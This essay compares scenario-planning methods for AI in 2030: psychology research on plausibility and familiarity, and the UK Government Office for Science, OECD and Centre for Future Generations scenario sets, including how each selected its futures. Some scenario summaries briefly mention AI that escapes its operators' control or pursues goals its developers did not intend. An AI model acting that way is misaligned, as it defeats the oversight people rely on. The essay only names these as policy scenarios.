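Another difficulty is that the new instruction sets no upper limit, whereas Shackle's decision makers attend to outcomes that are not too surprising. An official asked for a surprising loss of office jobs by 2030 could say 40%, 60% or 90%, and the group would have no basis in the instruction for choosing between them. The team had also drawn the diagrams in advance, and the participants only moved numbers up and down. The experiment therefore cannot show whether "surprising" would lead a group to think of causes it would otherwise have missed, which is the more valuable kind of imagination.

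### Familiarity and hope

Other research supports the broader charge against plausibility. Derbyshire and colleagues cite the psychologists Connell and Keane, who hold that a scenario is plausible if it is conceptually consistent with what people know to have happened in the past. They also cite a 2019 study by Walton and colleagues, in which participants in scenario planning judged plausibility by "what has gone on before" and explicitly used their own past experience as a frame of reference. Walton's study is particularly relevant because it concerns scenario planning itself. But it describes where people start, and they can still reason from experience to something new.

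In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues use an example from Connell and Keane's work. If a bottle rolls off a shelf and smashes on the floor, the story seems plausible, because most people have seen fragile things fall and break. If the bottle melts on the floor instead, the story seems much less plausible. It could still happen, for instance in a metal room heated like an oven. People who hear about the heat have a reason to change their minds, even if they have never seen a bottle melt. Both judgments draw on past knowledge, but the second draws on knowledge about heat and glass and doesn't require a memory of a similar event.

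Familiarity can also distort judgments of likelihood. In *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, Fox and Levav questioned 135 business students at Duke University. The students followed men's basketball closely but mostly knew little about fencing. One group had to choose whether Duke was more likely to beat its rival, the University of North Carolina, at basketball or at fencing, and 75% chose basketball. The other group had to choose whether North Carolina was more likely to beat Duke at basketball or at fencing. A win for one team is a loss for the other, so if the groups held similar beliefs, only about 25% of the second group should have chosen basketball, but 44% did.

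Fox and Levav argue that the bias arises because people comparing two events concentrate on the reasons why each might happen and neglect the reasons why it might not. People know more reasons of both kinds for a familiar event, so the event seems more likely, and so does its opposite. The bias was weaker when people had to give a probability for each event, presumably because choosing a number makes them consider both sides. The study did not ask about plausibility, so it supports the charge only indirectly. It is still awkward for workshop practitioners, because it suggests that the numbers they avoid could reduce this bias.

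Plausibility can also follow what people hope for. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked undergraduates to choose an assignment due within three weeks and write a story about how they would finish it. Depending on their group, students wrote a realistic, best-case or worst-case story, then rated its plausibility from 0 to 10. Realistic stories averaged 8.63, best cases 7.38 and worst cases 4.22.

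The completion times in the worst-case stories were about as far from the real ones as those in the other stories, but too late instead of too early, so a difference in accuracy doesn't justify these ratings. The students also disregarded their worst cases when they predicted when they would finish. None of them expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did.

Wishful thinking is only part of the explanation. A worst-case story mentioned almost six problems on average, whereas a realistic one mentioned fewer than one, and a story with six specific problems is improbable by the conjunction rule. Four raters with no stake in the assignments also gave the worst cases the lowest plausibility scores, though the gap was smaller. But in later experiments, Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people disregarded pessimistic stories about their own work, plausible or not, and considered such stories when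 predicting when somebody else would finish.

For scenario planning, this may be a more serious problem than familiarity. Students are familiar with late assignments. Officials who run a benefit system might likewise find its failure implausible even though they have seen other systems fail. Changing "plausible" to "surprising" would not necessarily help, because they could write down a surprising failure and then ignore it when they set the budget, as the students ignored their worst cases.

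### Plausibility as a check on each step

Defenders of plausibility can reply that it involves checking how the parts of a story fit together. Klein and colleagues studied 23 cases in which people tried to make sense of complex situations. In the model they developed from these cases, a person builds a story as a chain of states and judges whether each transition makes sense. If one doesn't, the story needs a different step or a better explanation.

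Their review includes an example by Isberner and Kern-Isberner. "Frank has a broken pipe. He calls the plumber" is plausible, while "Frank has a broken leg. He calls the plumber" is not. Broken legs and plumbers are both familiar, and the second story fails because a broken leg is no reason to call a plumber. The combination is also unfamiliar, but if Frank's neighbour is a plumber with a van who can drive him to hospital, the story becomes plausible without becoming more common.

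This account fits scenario writing well, because a workshop story also has to explain how each event leads to the next. But it is limited as evidence, because Klein and colleagues did not compare good and bad judgments of plausibility across a set of forecasts, and people making sense of a situation already have evidence about it that nobody has about 2030. Checking each step also does not stop people from breaking the conjunction rule, since every step of the ministry's improbable story about benefit claims would pass.

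Other scholars also treat plausibility as more than familiarity. Urueña, whom Derbyshire and colleagues cite, argues that the plausible adapts better to different decisions than the probable, and that it includes the probable and extends beyond it. If so, plausible ranges should be wider than probable ones, but the experiment found at best weak evidence of this. The team drew on Urueña, and on Schmidt-Scheele's research into how people assess energy scenarios, to choose statements for a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. One of the four statements about plausibility was that an outcome fits with prior knowledge and experience. The others were that its causes are coherent, that it follows from a compelling story and that nothing might block it.

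Participants scored how well these and seven other statements described the word they had worked with, and the team looked for statements that people scored in similar ways. According to the abstract, people interpreted "probable" and "plausible" similarly, but the detailed results are more mixed. In the "surprising" group, the statements about likelihood and plausibility formed one cluster. In the "plausible" group, coherent causes, a compelling story and the absence of obstacles formed one cluster, and being likely and having strong evidence formed another. The "probable" group also kept most of the two kinds of statement apart.

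The questionnaire is less helpful on familiarity. The statement that an outcome "has happened many times before" was associated with likelihood in the "plausible" group but with the coherent story in the "probable" group. The paper's appendix words this statement differently, as an outcome that people strongly expect to happen, so it is unclear which version the participants read.

A workshop also gives people a chance to revise their first impressions, which the experiment did not. In *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, Eidinow and Ramirez describe plausibility as something people build in conversation. One person proposes a story, another asks how it could come about, and the first revises it until both accept it. They then take it to a third person, who may raise new objections, a process Eidinow and Ramirez compare to debugging software. But they also argue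 that a story's form and the listeners' shared culture affect whether it feels right. A group whose members share the same assumptions could resolve every objection they think of without questioning those assumptions, as the leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center did with commercial spaceflight.

In a related experiment, the experimenters tested an earlier idea that scenarios widen people's view of the future through the conjunction fallacy, because detailed stories make extreme outcomes seem more probable, but found no sign of this. The British Academy of Management's summary of the project, *The effect of scenario planning on individuals' perceptions of uncertain futures*, suggests that any widening is more likely to come from groups discussing uncomfortable issues in a structured way. If that is correct, a 20-minute task for people working alone leaves out the most important part of a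 workshop.

In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) defend studying one part of the process at a time. They compare it to medicine, where researchers test a drug and a social treatment separately even if they expect the two to work better together. They also stress that no single study is enough and that knowledge comes from a body of them. Both points are reasonable, but the second is a reason not to change workshop practice because of this experiment alone. The natural next step would be to test the three words with groups who discuss their answers to many questions with known outcomes.

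### How far "merely" is justified

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "familiar". An event can be familiar because something like it has happened before, or because we know what would cause it, even if the event itself would be new. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, but engineers could explain the stages of the journey years earlier.

If "familiar" refers to past events, "merely" is too strong. People can accept a story without precedent when someone explains each step, and they reject stories made of everyday parts when the steps don't connect. If "familiar" refers to everything people know about how the world works, the charge is true but is a weak objection to plausibility in particular, because forecasters who estimate probabilities and people who try to imagine surprises have to use the same knowledge.

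It is fair to make the narrower criticism that practitioners have little evidence when they claim that the word "plausible" by itself frees people from the past. When people answer alone and quickly, the futures they call "plausible" seem to differ from the present little more than those they call "probable", and they tend to find bad outcomes implausible when their own plans are at stake.

The labour ministry could use both words in turn. If the facilitator had first asked for a surprising loss of office jobs by 2030, the 60% that the group dismissed as implausible would have been a legitimate answer. The officials could then have worked out what would have to happen: AI models would have to handle most office work by about 2028, employers would have to adopt them within two years, and dismissal law would have to allow redundancies on that scale. The officials might still have rejected the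 figure, but they would have had to say which of these steps they did not believe.

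## UK government and OECD scenarios: what counts as plausible for AI by 2030

When many officials plan from the same scenarios, someone must decide for all of them which futures count as plausible. The British Government Office for Science has done this twice for AI in 2030. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises its members on policy, published its own set of scenarios in February 2026. None of the three sets includes probabilities. The Government Office for Science substantially changed what it counted as plausible between its two editions, and the OECD rules out almost nothing.

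### From 32 futures to five

The first British set is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). The team wrote it quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November, dated it January 2024 and published it in April 2025. More than 70 experts from companies, universities and government contributed. The report uses "plausible" to mean that these experts "generally felt these scenarios could happen".

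The team combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, in which planners list every combination of outcomes and strike out those that don't fit together. They chose five critical uncertainties, meaning important and highly uncertain factors: how capable AI becomes, who controls access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far nations cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

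To shorten the list, the team compared each outcome with every outcome on the other uncertainties and looked for implausible or incoherent pairs. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way (2³ = 8). The team removed 19 of the 32 combinations, which takes at least three such judgments but perhaps not many more. One mistaken judgment could therefore have wrongly removed a quarter of the original combinations. For example, the experts thought that very capable AI fitted best with tight control by large companies. If the team had gone further and ruled out very capable AI with open access, it would have lost one of its final five scenarios.

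Experts then voted on the remaining 13 scenarios to help pick five that were diverse and interesting. The other eight had also passed as plausible but were dropped because they would have taught officials less.

The team also made two larger choices to make the scenarios useful. They left out every largely benign future, although they considered such futures plausible, because they wanted officials to test policies against difficult problems. They also left out any new action by the British government, so that officials could try out actions of their own. Yet the report calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so all five scenarios share a premise that the team did not believe. These choices are reasonable for testing policies, but a reader who takes the scenarios as a guide to what could happen will get a gloomy and distorted picture.

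The team did consider likelihood to some extent. It classed superintelligence, an AI that exceeds all humans at all cognitive tasks, as a wildcard that was possible but unlikely by 2030, and left it out of the five scenarios.

The office also wanted to know what the public found plausible. The research company Thinks brought together 32 people in three places and showed them summaries of the scenarios. Each person attended one workshop in person and another online.

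| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What participants thought of its plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release very capable agents that anyone can misuse | Largely plausible; some felt it was already starting to happen |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies use capable but narrow systems to replace workers | Inevitable, along with the public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, and a flood of fraud | Somewhat plausible if government regulates badly |
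| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company launches a system that it says matches humans at most cognitive tasks | Mixed; some found it quite plausible given the pace of development |
| AI Disappoints | Slow progress, and investors lose interest | Divided; some recalled earlier hypes, others expected society to keep pushing AI forward |

Participants mostly argued from what they had already seen, whether early signs of misuse or technologies that had fallen short of their publicity. Hope seems to have influenced them less than it did the students who found their best-case stories more plausible than their worst. Participants liked the AI Disappoints scenario most because it avoided the frightening risks, but they disagreed about whether it was realistic. This evidence is thin because the group was small, the report gives no ratings, and the facilitators had explained that the scenarios concentrated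 on risks.

### What changed by 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced the original scenarios with a new set. The team made the effect on jobs a separate, sixth uncertainty and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six, which allows 15,625 combinations, too many to compare one by one. The report describes the elimination and the vote as steps in making the original set. For the new set, the team updated the evidence and the scales, rewrote the scenarios, and tested the drafts through expert workshops and peer review.

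| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption falls from 2 to 1; more attention to new uses for existing AI |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1; more attention to the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | The two merge; safety falls from 4 to 1 |
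| None | Augmented Growth | New, to balance risks with opportunities |

The capability score of the "Wild West" scenario fell from 3 to 1 in the 2026 edition, even though the AI in it became much stronger. In the 2023 version, AI in 2030 could clone voices and make long, convincing videos. In the 2026 version, Open Frontier, it writes nearly all code, outperforms experts at cybersecurity and occasionally escapes its operators' control. A score of 1 in the 2026 edition still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and the team lowered the score to show that even this much progress would now count as a slowdown.

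Much of the slowest scenario, AI Disappoints, also became outdated four years early. In it, AI systems in 2030 still struggled with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and only organisations that had overcome practical obstacles used semi-autonomous agents. By June 2026, the office was describing existing systems that reason through multi-step problems and carry out long tasks with little human help.

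Augmented Growth is the nearest thing to the benign future that the first team had excluded. AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and unemployment remains stable. (The scenario stretches the rule against British government action. It has the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, agree on safety standards.)

A scenario like Augmented Growth can reassure officials, but it can also help them see where a policy would work well. The labour ministry's retraining scheme would probably do best in this scenario, because there are many new roles to train people for. In Slow Burn, relatively few workers lose their jobs, and in Transformation Economy, only half of the workers AI replaces find new work. Officials who tested the scheme only against harsh scenarios might underrate it.

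### Evidence or familiarity

Evidence should change which scenarios count as plausible. If AI can already do something in 2026, a scenario in which it still can't in 2030 deserves little attention. But familiarity would have a similar effect, since people who work with AI agents every day stop finding them strange. Either could explain why the slow scenarios now assume more capable AI than they used to.

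Telling them apart requires a case where they differ, such as a future that nobody has yet experienced but for which the evidence has strengthened. The merger that produced Take-Off is close to such a case. The earlier scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI combined very capable AI with open access. In Take-Off, the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. No scenario in the 2026 set scores both above 1 on capability and above 3 on access.

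Yet the same report finds that an open-weight model currently matches a closed one after about three months, which counts somewhat in favour of the missing combination. The report also argues that highly capable AI will probably need so much data and computing power that a few large companies control it, but this is a reason to think open access less likely, not impossible. The team says it merged the scenarios because they overlapped, since both dealt with AI that pursues goals its operators did not intend. The combination was probably lost as a side effect of editing, and neither evidence nor familiarity seems to have removed it.

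The team's other reasons for their changes are also mostly about coherence or presentation. They raised adoption in Transformation Economy because AI could not displace so many workers unless many firms used it, and they lowered safety in Take-Off to match its theme. They cite no event or measurement for any change in their comparison of the two editions. The report has a completely rewritten review of the evidence, which may well have shaped the scenarios, but readers can't trace which finding changed which scenario.

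The 2023 edition made a better check possible, because each scenario listed turning points for 2025. In AI Disappoints, an "AI bust" caused a brief financial crisis. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a shortage of data centres pushed developers towards narrow systems. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a major new architecture ended worries that larger models would stop improving.

According to the 2026 edition, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the leading developers kept building general systems. So neither the bust nor the turn to narrow AI had happened. But training models to reason brought large gains, which is fairly close to the turning point in the Knife Edge scenario, though it was a new training method, not a new architecture.

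Slow Burn also has a market correction, but in 2028. The comparison of the editions doesn't mention that the crash has moved three years later. Scenario writers are entitled to move it, because a crash could happen in 2028 whether or not one happened in 2025. But if they can always postpone the event that causes a scenario, no evidence will ever make that scenario implausible.

Officials could find out what changes their experts' minds by asking each one to write down which observations, if made before the next edition, would lead them to give up a scenario. If experts then kept a scenario despite those observations, or dropped it without them, something other than the evidence they had thought important would be influencing them.

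### The slowest trajectory and the mathematics of 2026

Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the slowest of the 2026 edition's three trajectories for AI capability. In both scenarios, AI in 2030 outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, but remains "limited at producing novel insights". It is also limited at open-ended tasks and at retaining skills it learns after release.

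In mathematics, AI passed that limit within months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which might need less insight than proofs, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of recent human results.

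Treating mathematics as a special case would defend much of the slow trajectory, but not the general statement about novel insights. The office lists parts of mathematics among the "verifiable domains", where a computer can check whether an answer is correct, so developers can train AI more effectively. Nobody can check a foreign policy or a business strategy that way, and AI may still be poor at negotiating or setting goals in 2030. But problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades usually need new ideas, even if the solutions are easy to check. The office also names mathematics as a field where AI far outperforms experts only in its middle trajectory, in which rapid progress continues.

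The slow trajectory also has a problem with its timing. The office cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that models can complete about half the time. The time a person would need for such tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The office also cites a slower rate, one doubling every seven months, across many kinds of task.

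In the slow trajectory, AI in 2030 completes tasks that would take an experienced person "days". But in both scenarios that follow this trajectory, progress slows only after 2028. Even if the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 350 hours by the end of 2028, or roughly two months of full-time work. To reach only "days" by 2030, progress would have to slow almost at once. The comparison is inexact, because METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time and the scenario may assume more dependable work, but a slowdown after 2028 still doesn't fit well with AI that can do only "days" of work in 2030.

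The team wrote about outcomes in 2030 instead of following individual models so that the scenarios would stay relevant as AI improved, but at least one outcome was out of date within six months.

### The OECD's four classes

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, sorts the possibilities into four classes. It focuses on what the most advanced AI systems can do and largely leaves aside who uses them or how governments respond.

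| Class | The most advanced AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | About as capable as in 2025; does tasks that take people hours, with much human help |
| Progress Slows | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress Continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

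The scenarios also describe AI by its scores on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. AI systems in late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. If progress stalls, these scores stay the same. If it slows, AI gains one point each in language, social interaction, problem solving and the ability to monitor its own reasoning. Each class of scenario has variants in which some abilities advance faster than others. In a variant of Progress Slows, for example, simple robots learn to cope with clutter and changing light. Progress Accelerates has one variant with artificial general intelligence and another with superintelligence.

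Hobbs and colleagues argue that progress could stall if larger models stop bringing gains, or if training in reasoning fails to help much outside mathematics and coding. But they also note that researchers have regularly found better algorithms, and that even disappointing gains would add up to some improvement. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of the four classes or their variants, and the experts they consulted agreed.

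The British report of 2024 treated superintelligence by 2030 as a wildcard, while the OECD included it in its plausible range in 2026. The two organisations applied different tests, so the difference doesn't measure how far expert opinion moved, and officials could not assume that "plausible" meant the same thing in both documents.

Historical comparisons support some of the classes. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Researchers discovered antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, until they had found the easy ones. These comparisons make a slowdown in AI feel familiar and prove that a fast-moving technology can stop improving, but they are little evidence of whether AI will. Engineers know that airliners stopped getting faster because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, whereas Hobbs and colleagues can only list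 possible limits of this kind for AI.

### A test that every future passes

In March 2025, the OECD's expert group discussed a proposal for mutually exclusive scenarios that included assessing "the relative likelihood of each scenario", according to the meeting summary (OECD, 2025). The finished paper assigns no probabilities, citing uncertainty about AI's future.

The four classes range from no progress to AI that surpasses people, so they cover nearly every possibility except AI getting worse. The objection of Shell's planners, that nobody can list all the possible futures, therefore has little force here, and each expert could have given a rough weight for each class. The paper's better argument for omitting weights is that the experts had low confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. But an expert can express low confidence with a wide range, such as 5% to 30%, which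 would give officials more information than the word "plausible", which covers everything from a remote chance to a near certainty.

A criterion that excludes no scenarios can't help officials choose between them, but it can correct overconfidence. A minister who is sure that AI will stop improving, or that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, is claiming more than the experts thought anyone could know. The paper gives officials a reason to ask the minister for evidence.

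A regular review would also have counted against the Progress Stalls class. The OECD paper came out in February 2026 and uses evidence up to October 2025. In this class, AI in mid-2030 can complete four-hour software tasks about half the time, a figure based on doubling the 2025 level. The METR figure that the British office cites for February 2026 is three times as high. The class also describes AI in 2030 as able to do some university-level mathematics but struggling with novel problems, which results from 2026 contradict.

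Progress Stalls, as originally written, is no longer possible because AI has already surpassed its 2025 abilities. Progress could still plateau from 2027. Rapid progress up to now does not guarantee more of it, and investment could collapse, as the experts at the March 2025 meeting thought a plateau would probably imply. But AI would then level off well above its 2025 abilities, in a world closer to Progress Slows. Officials therefore need to rewrite what this class of scenario describes, as well as its date. A plan that works only if AI stops improving soon could still succeed, but not one that works only if AI in 2030 is no better than in 2025.

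### A shared range instead of a bet

The best defence of both organisations is that officials need a shared range of possible futures rather than a single prediction. Hobbs and colleagues want to give governments a common starting point for policy discussions, and the foreword to the 2026 British edition expresses hope for a "shared baseline" across departments.

A common set of scenarios lets departments compare how well their plans would work under the same conditions, without first agreeing on probabilities. If each department imagines its own future, the finance ministry may count on tax revenue from an AI boom while the labour ministry budgets for mass unemployment. A single official forecast would make their plans consistent, but all the plans would fail together if the forecast was wrong.

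However, the range tends to narrow when people use the scenarios. A case study in the 2026 edition describes how the British health department treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, leaving out both slow scenarios. The department reasoned that the question for health and social care was how to deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist.

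That may well be right, and the three scenarios probably put more pressure on a health system than the others. But the choice combines two judgments, that slow progress is unlikely and that it would matter less, and the case study doesn't separate them. The difference matters for spending, because if slow progress is merely unlikely, the department should still check how much it would lose by buying systems that turn out to need constant supervision. The shared set gave no probabilities, so the department had no agreed estimate to dispute.

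When government departments plan with the same range of scenarios, they all miss the possibilities it leaves out. The British scenarios with high adoption and many lost jobs depend on a list of conditions, including that the UK keeps its access to AI models in other countries. They treat tighter American restrictions mainly as a danger for the 2030s, but the US suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models three days before the report came out.

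If the labour ministry tested its manual fallback for benefit payments against scenarios with the same condition, the fallback would look like a waste of money in the futures where the ministry depends most on AI. The Government Office for Science recommends trying unexpected shocks on each scenario, so the officials could add a loss of access themselves, but only if they thought of it.

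## Centre for Future Generations: choosing scenarios for their policy relevance

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels institute that advises policymakers on new technologies, published five scenarios for advanced AI in July 2025. It gave usefulness more weight than the British officials did when choosing which futures to describe. It wanted the scenarios to be plausible, but left out plausible futures that it thought less relevant to policy, including one it did not consider unlikely.

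### From 25 parameters to ten endings

The institute's researchers started with 25 parameters, or factors that could shape the course of AI (their published tables list only 22). They included a parameter if a change in it would alter an important decision. Their examples were redirecting billions in AI investment, reshaping international agreements and changing the priorities of safety research.

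They then looked for parameters as independent of each other as possible. They set aside "upstream" factors such as a global recession, which matter mainly through their effect on other parameters, and "downstream" ones such as job losses, which mostly follow from the others. They turned each of the remaining nine into a yes-or-no question.

| Parameter | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paying jobs |
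| Automated AI research | AI agents could make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast, even if nobody uses them for it |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developers' goals, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
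| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
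| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most advanced AI under a binding agreement |

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and removed every combination that contained one. The British team had cut 32 combinations to five in much the same way. The researchers then discussed which of the remaining futures were "must-haves" and grouped them into ten main stories. After feedback from experts, the researchers turned these into five scenarios with two endings each. Each scenario is relevant to a choice that governments face.

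| Scenario | Endings | A choice it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | Whether to restrict open-weight models |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | How far to depend on a few American companies |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | What an international agreement should cover |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World | How to verify limits on military AI |
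| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | How far to trust AI systems that seem to share our goals |

The researchers considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. They wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it, instead of asking which was more probable.

### What four exclusions remove

The institute published only four of its exclusions, as examples, so a count based on them can illustrate the method but can't reproduce the actual selection.

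| Answers struck out together | The institute's reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | The first two cannot both be true without an agreement | Consistency |
| US–China rivalry, no automated AI research | Such an arms race is unrealistic | Realism |
| No scalable alignment, no automated AI research | Alignment matters less when AI is less capable | Relevance |
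| Powerful open-weight models, no adequate guardrails | Futures with misuse matter more for policy | Relevance |

The first rule fixes three of the nine answers, so it removes 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The second fixes two and removes 2⁷ = 128. Sixteen combinations break both rules, so together they remove 64 + 128 − 16 = 176 and leave 336.

Adding the two relevance rules leaves 210 combinations. The open-weight rule leaves three of the four ways to answer its two questions, and the front-runner rule leaves seven of eight. The other two rules share the question about automated research, and together they leave five of the eight ways to answer the questions on research, alignment and rivalry. No rule covers the question about economically useful agents, so both answers remain possible, and 3 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 210. The relevance rules remove 126 combinations, more than a third of those that had passed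 as consistent and realistic.

The rules also tilt the list towards rapid progress. AI can automate its own research in half of the original 512 combinations, but in 80% of the remaining 210 (168 of them). This is a share of combinations, not a probability, since some combinations are far more likely than others. But researchers who pick their stories from such a list will mostly see futures in which AI speeds up its own development. The published set is more balanced, because this does not happen in two of the five scenarios, Plateau and Big AI.

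Taken literally, the alignment rule means that scalable alignment is solved in every remaining future without automated research, even though the institute considers the problem less important there. The Plateau scenario describes no such solution. The researchers probably meant to ignore the alignment question in slow futures, which would merge pairs of combinations instead of discarding any. If we apply the alignment rule first, it accounts for 56 of the 126 combinations, and the open-weight rule accounts for the other 70.

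The open-weight rule is the clearest case of selection by usefulness. The institute dropped futures in which anyone can download a powerful model but large-scale misuse doesn't follow. It writes that it excluded this combination "not because it is unlikely", but because it considered futures with misuse more useful to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

However, the published pair of answers seems to contradict this description. It combines powerful open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, where one would expect misuse. The institute wanted to keep that future. The guardrails question also covers closed models and biological design tools, so we can't infer from either answer whether people misuse open models. The mistake is probably only in the notation, because people do misuse open models in both Decentralised Mayhem and Take-off. Reversing the guardrails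 answer would still leave 210 combinations, but different ones.

### A Chinese lead and an early arms race

The front-runner rule depends on an unstated assumption about who is in front. If an American developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, it can't also be less than a year ahead of its closest Chinese rival. But if the front-runner is Chinese, there is no contradiction, since an American developer that is behind is certainly less than a year ahead. The rule therefore appears to exclude a Chinese lead of a year or more, except under a multilateral agreement. (The exception is presumably for an international consortium that leads both countries.)

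The institute could reply that a "narrow US lead" implies that the Americans are ahead. A long Chinese lead and a long American lead would then both count as a no on that question, so the method would not distinguish between two very different futures. The institute's explanation of the rule doesn't settle this, because it describes the narrow lead as an American lead of at least a year, the opposite of its own definition. China is not a year ahead in any of the ten endings. Such a lead may well be improbable, but the institute chose not to select by likelihood, and a Chinese lead would surely matter to European governments deciding whose AI to rely on.

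The institute ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without runaway gains in research. Its own Arms Race scenario is evidence against this reason. In the version in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the American president starts a secret project with three AI companies in the second half of 2026, after a model finds unknown security flaws in widely used software. China responds by uniting its AI companies in a state-backed consortium. AI agents dramatically speed up the American project only from late 2027. The scenario doesn't break the institute's rule, which applies to a future as a whole, but its governments start racing because of what AI can do for hackers, well before AI automates research.

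Events in 2025 and 2026 also make the exclusion look doubtful. The institute's definition of the rivalry requires both governments to have launched big projects to beat each other to a decisive strategic advantage. They can do this through investments of more than $10 billion, nationalisation or a far-reaching partnership with companies.

In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres, but the money was private. In November he launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy works with companies on an AI platform for science. His executive order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. China announced a state-backed fund in March 2025, intended to raise about 1 trillion yuan (some $138 billion) for AI and other advanced technologies, and in August it published a plan to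 spread AI through its economy. In June 2026 the United States treated AI as a security matter when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this restricted a company rather than starting a project to build something.

None of this clearly meets the whole definition. The Genesis Mission is largely a science programme, and the Chinese measures are mostly industrial policy, so the Centre for Future Generations could still argue that no arms race in its sense had begun. But by the end of 2025 both governments were backing AI on a large scale, while the Centre's *The closing window for AI governance*, written that summer, reported only early signs of AI speeding up parts of AI research. A scenario with an arms race but no automated research therefore seems realistic enough to keep. It would also raise the question, neglected in the published set, of what happens if two governments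 race for a military advantage that AI turns out not to provide.

### What the criterion gains

Selecting by relevance gives officials a set of scenarios they can use. Nobody can test a policy against 512 futures, or even 210, but officials can read five scenarios in an afternoon, and they are more likely to finish if each one bears on something they have to decide.

The British scenarios with high adoption and many lost jobs assumed that the country would keep its access to foreign AI models. Two scenarios in this set would be useful to the labour ministry because they raise the possibility of losing that access. In Silicon Blackmail, American companies threaten to withdraw from the EU unless it weakens its data protection rules. In Arms Race, the US government threatens to withdraw American AI products from Europe. Neither threat is carried out, but an official who reads about them is much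 more likely to ask what would happen to benefit payments if access were lost, and so to consider the manual fallback.

The institute has also used the scenarios to choose policies. Its *AI preparedness* identifies twenty policy options that the institute says perform well in all five. Officials don't need to know which future is likely if an option is good in every possible future. Testing an option against five scenarios can't show this, because it may still fail in a future that the institute left out.

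Many policies also do well in some scenarios and badly in others. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on the approach of the research group Convergence Analysis, says that this is the more common case and that planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely. The ministry would have to do this for its retraining scheme, which would probably do better in A Bright Winter, where people have time to adapt, than in Take-off, where governments launch similar schemes and find that AI may be able to do many of the new jobs within a year. The institute's set of scenarios can show officials this conflict but not how to resolve it.

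### Relevant to whose decisions

A scenario is relevant only to someone with a decision to make, so the choice of scenarios depends on whose decisions the selector has in mind. The institute's examples were about investment, treaties and safety research. It treated job losses as a "downstream" parameter, which appears in the stories but did not help to define the 512 combinations. In 2026 the Government Office for Science, which wrote for many departments, made the effect on jobs one of its six main uncertainties. Both choices are sensible for their intended readers, but a labour ministry would learn more about its own problem from the British scenarios.

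The missing future with powerful open-weight models and little misuse is another example. It is highly relevant to these officials. If a foreign government cut off the model that runs the benefit payments, an open-weight model on the ministry's own computers might be the best replacement, and it could make a team of trained clerks unnecessary.

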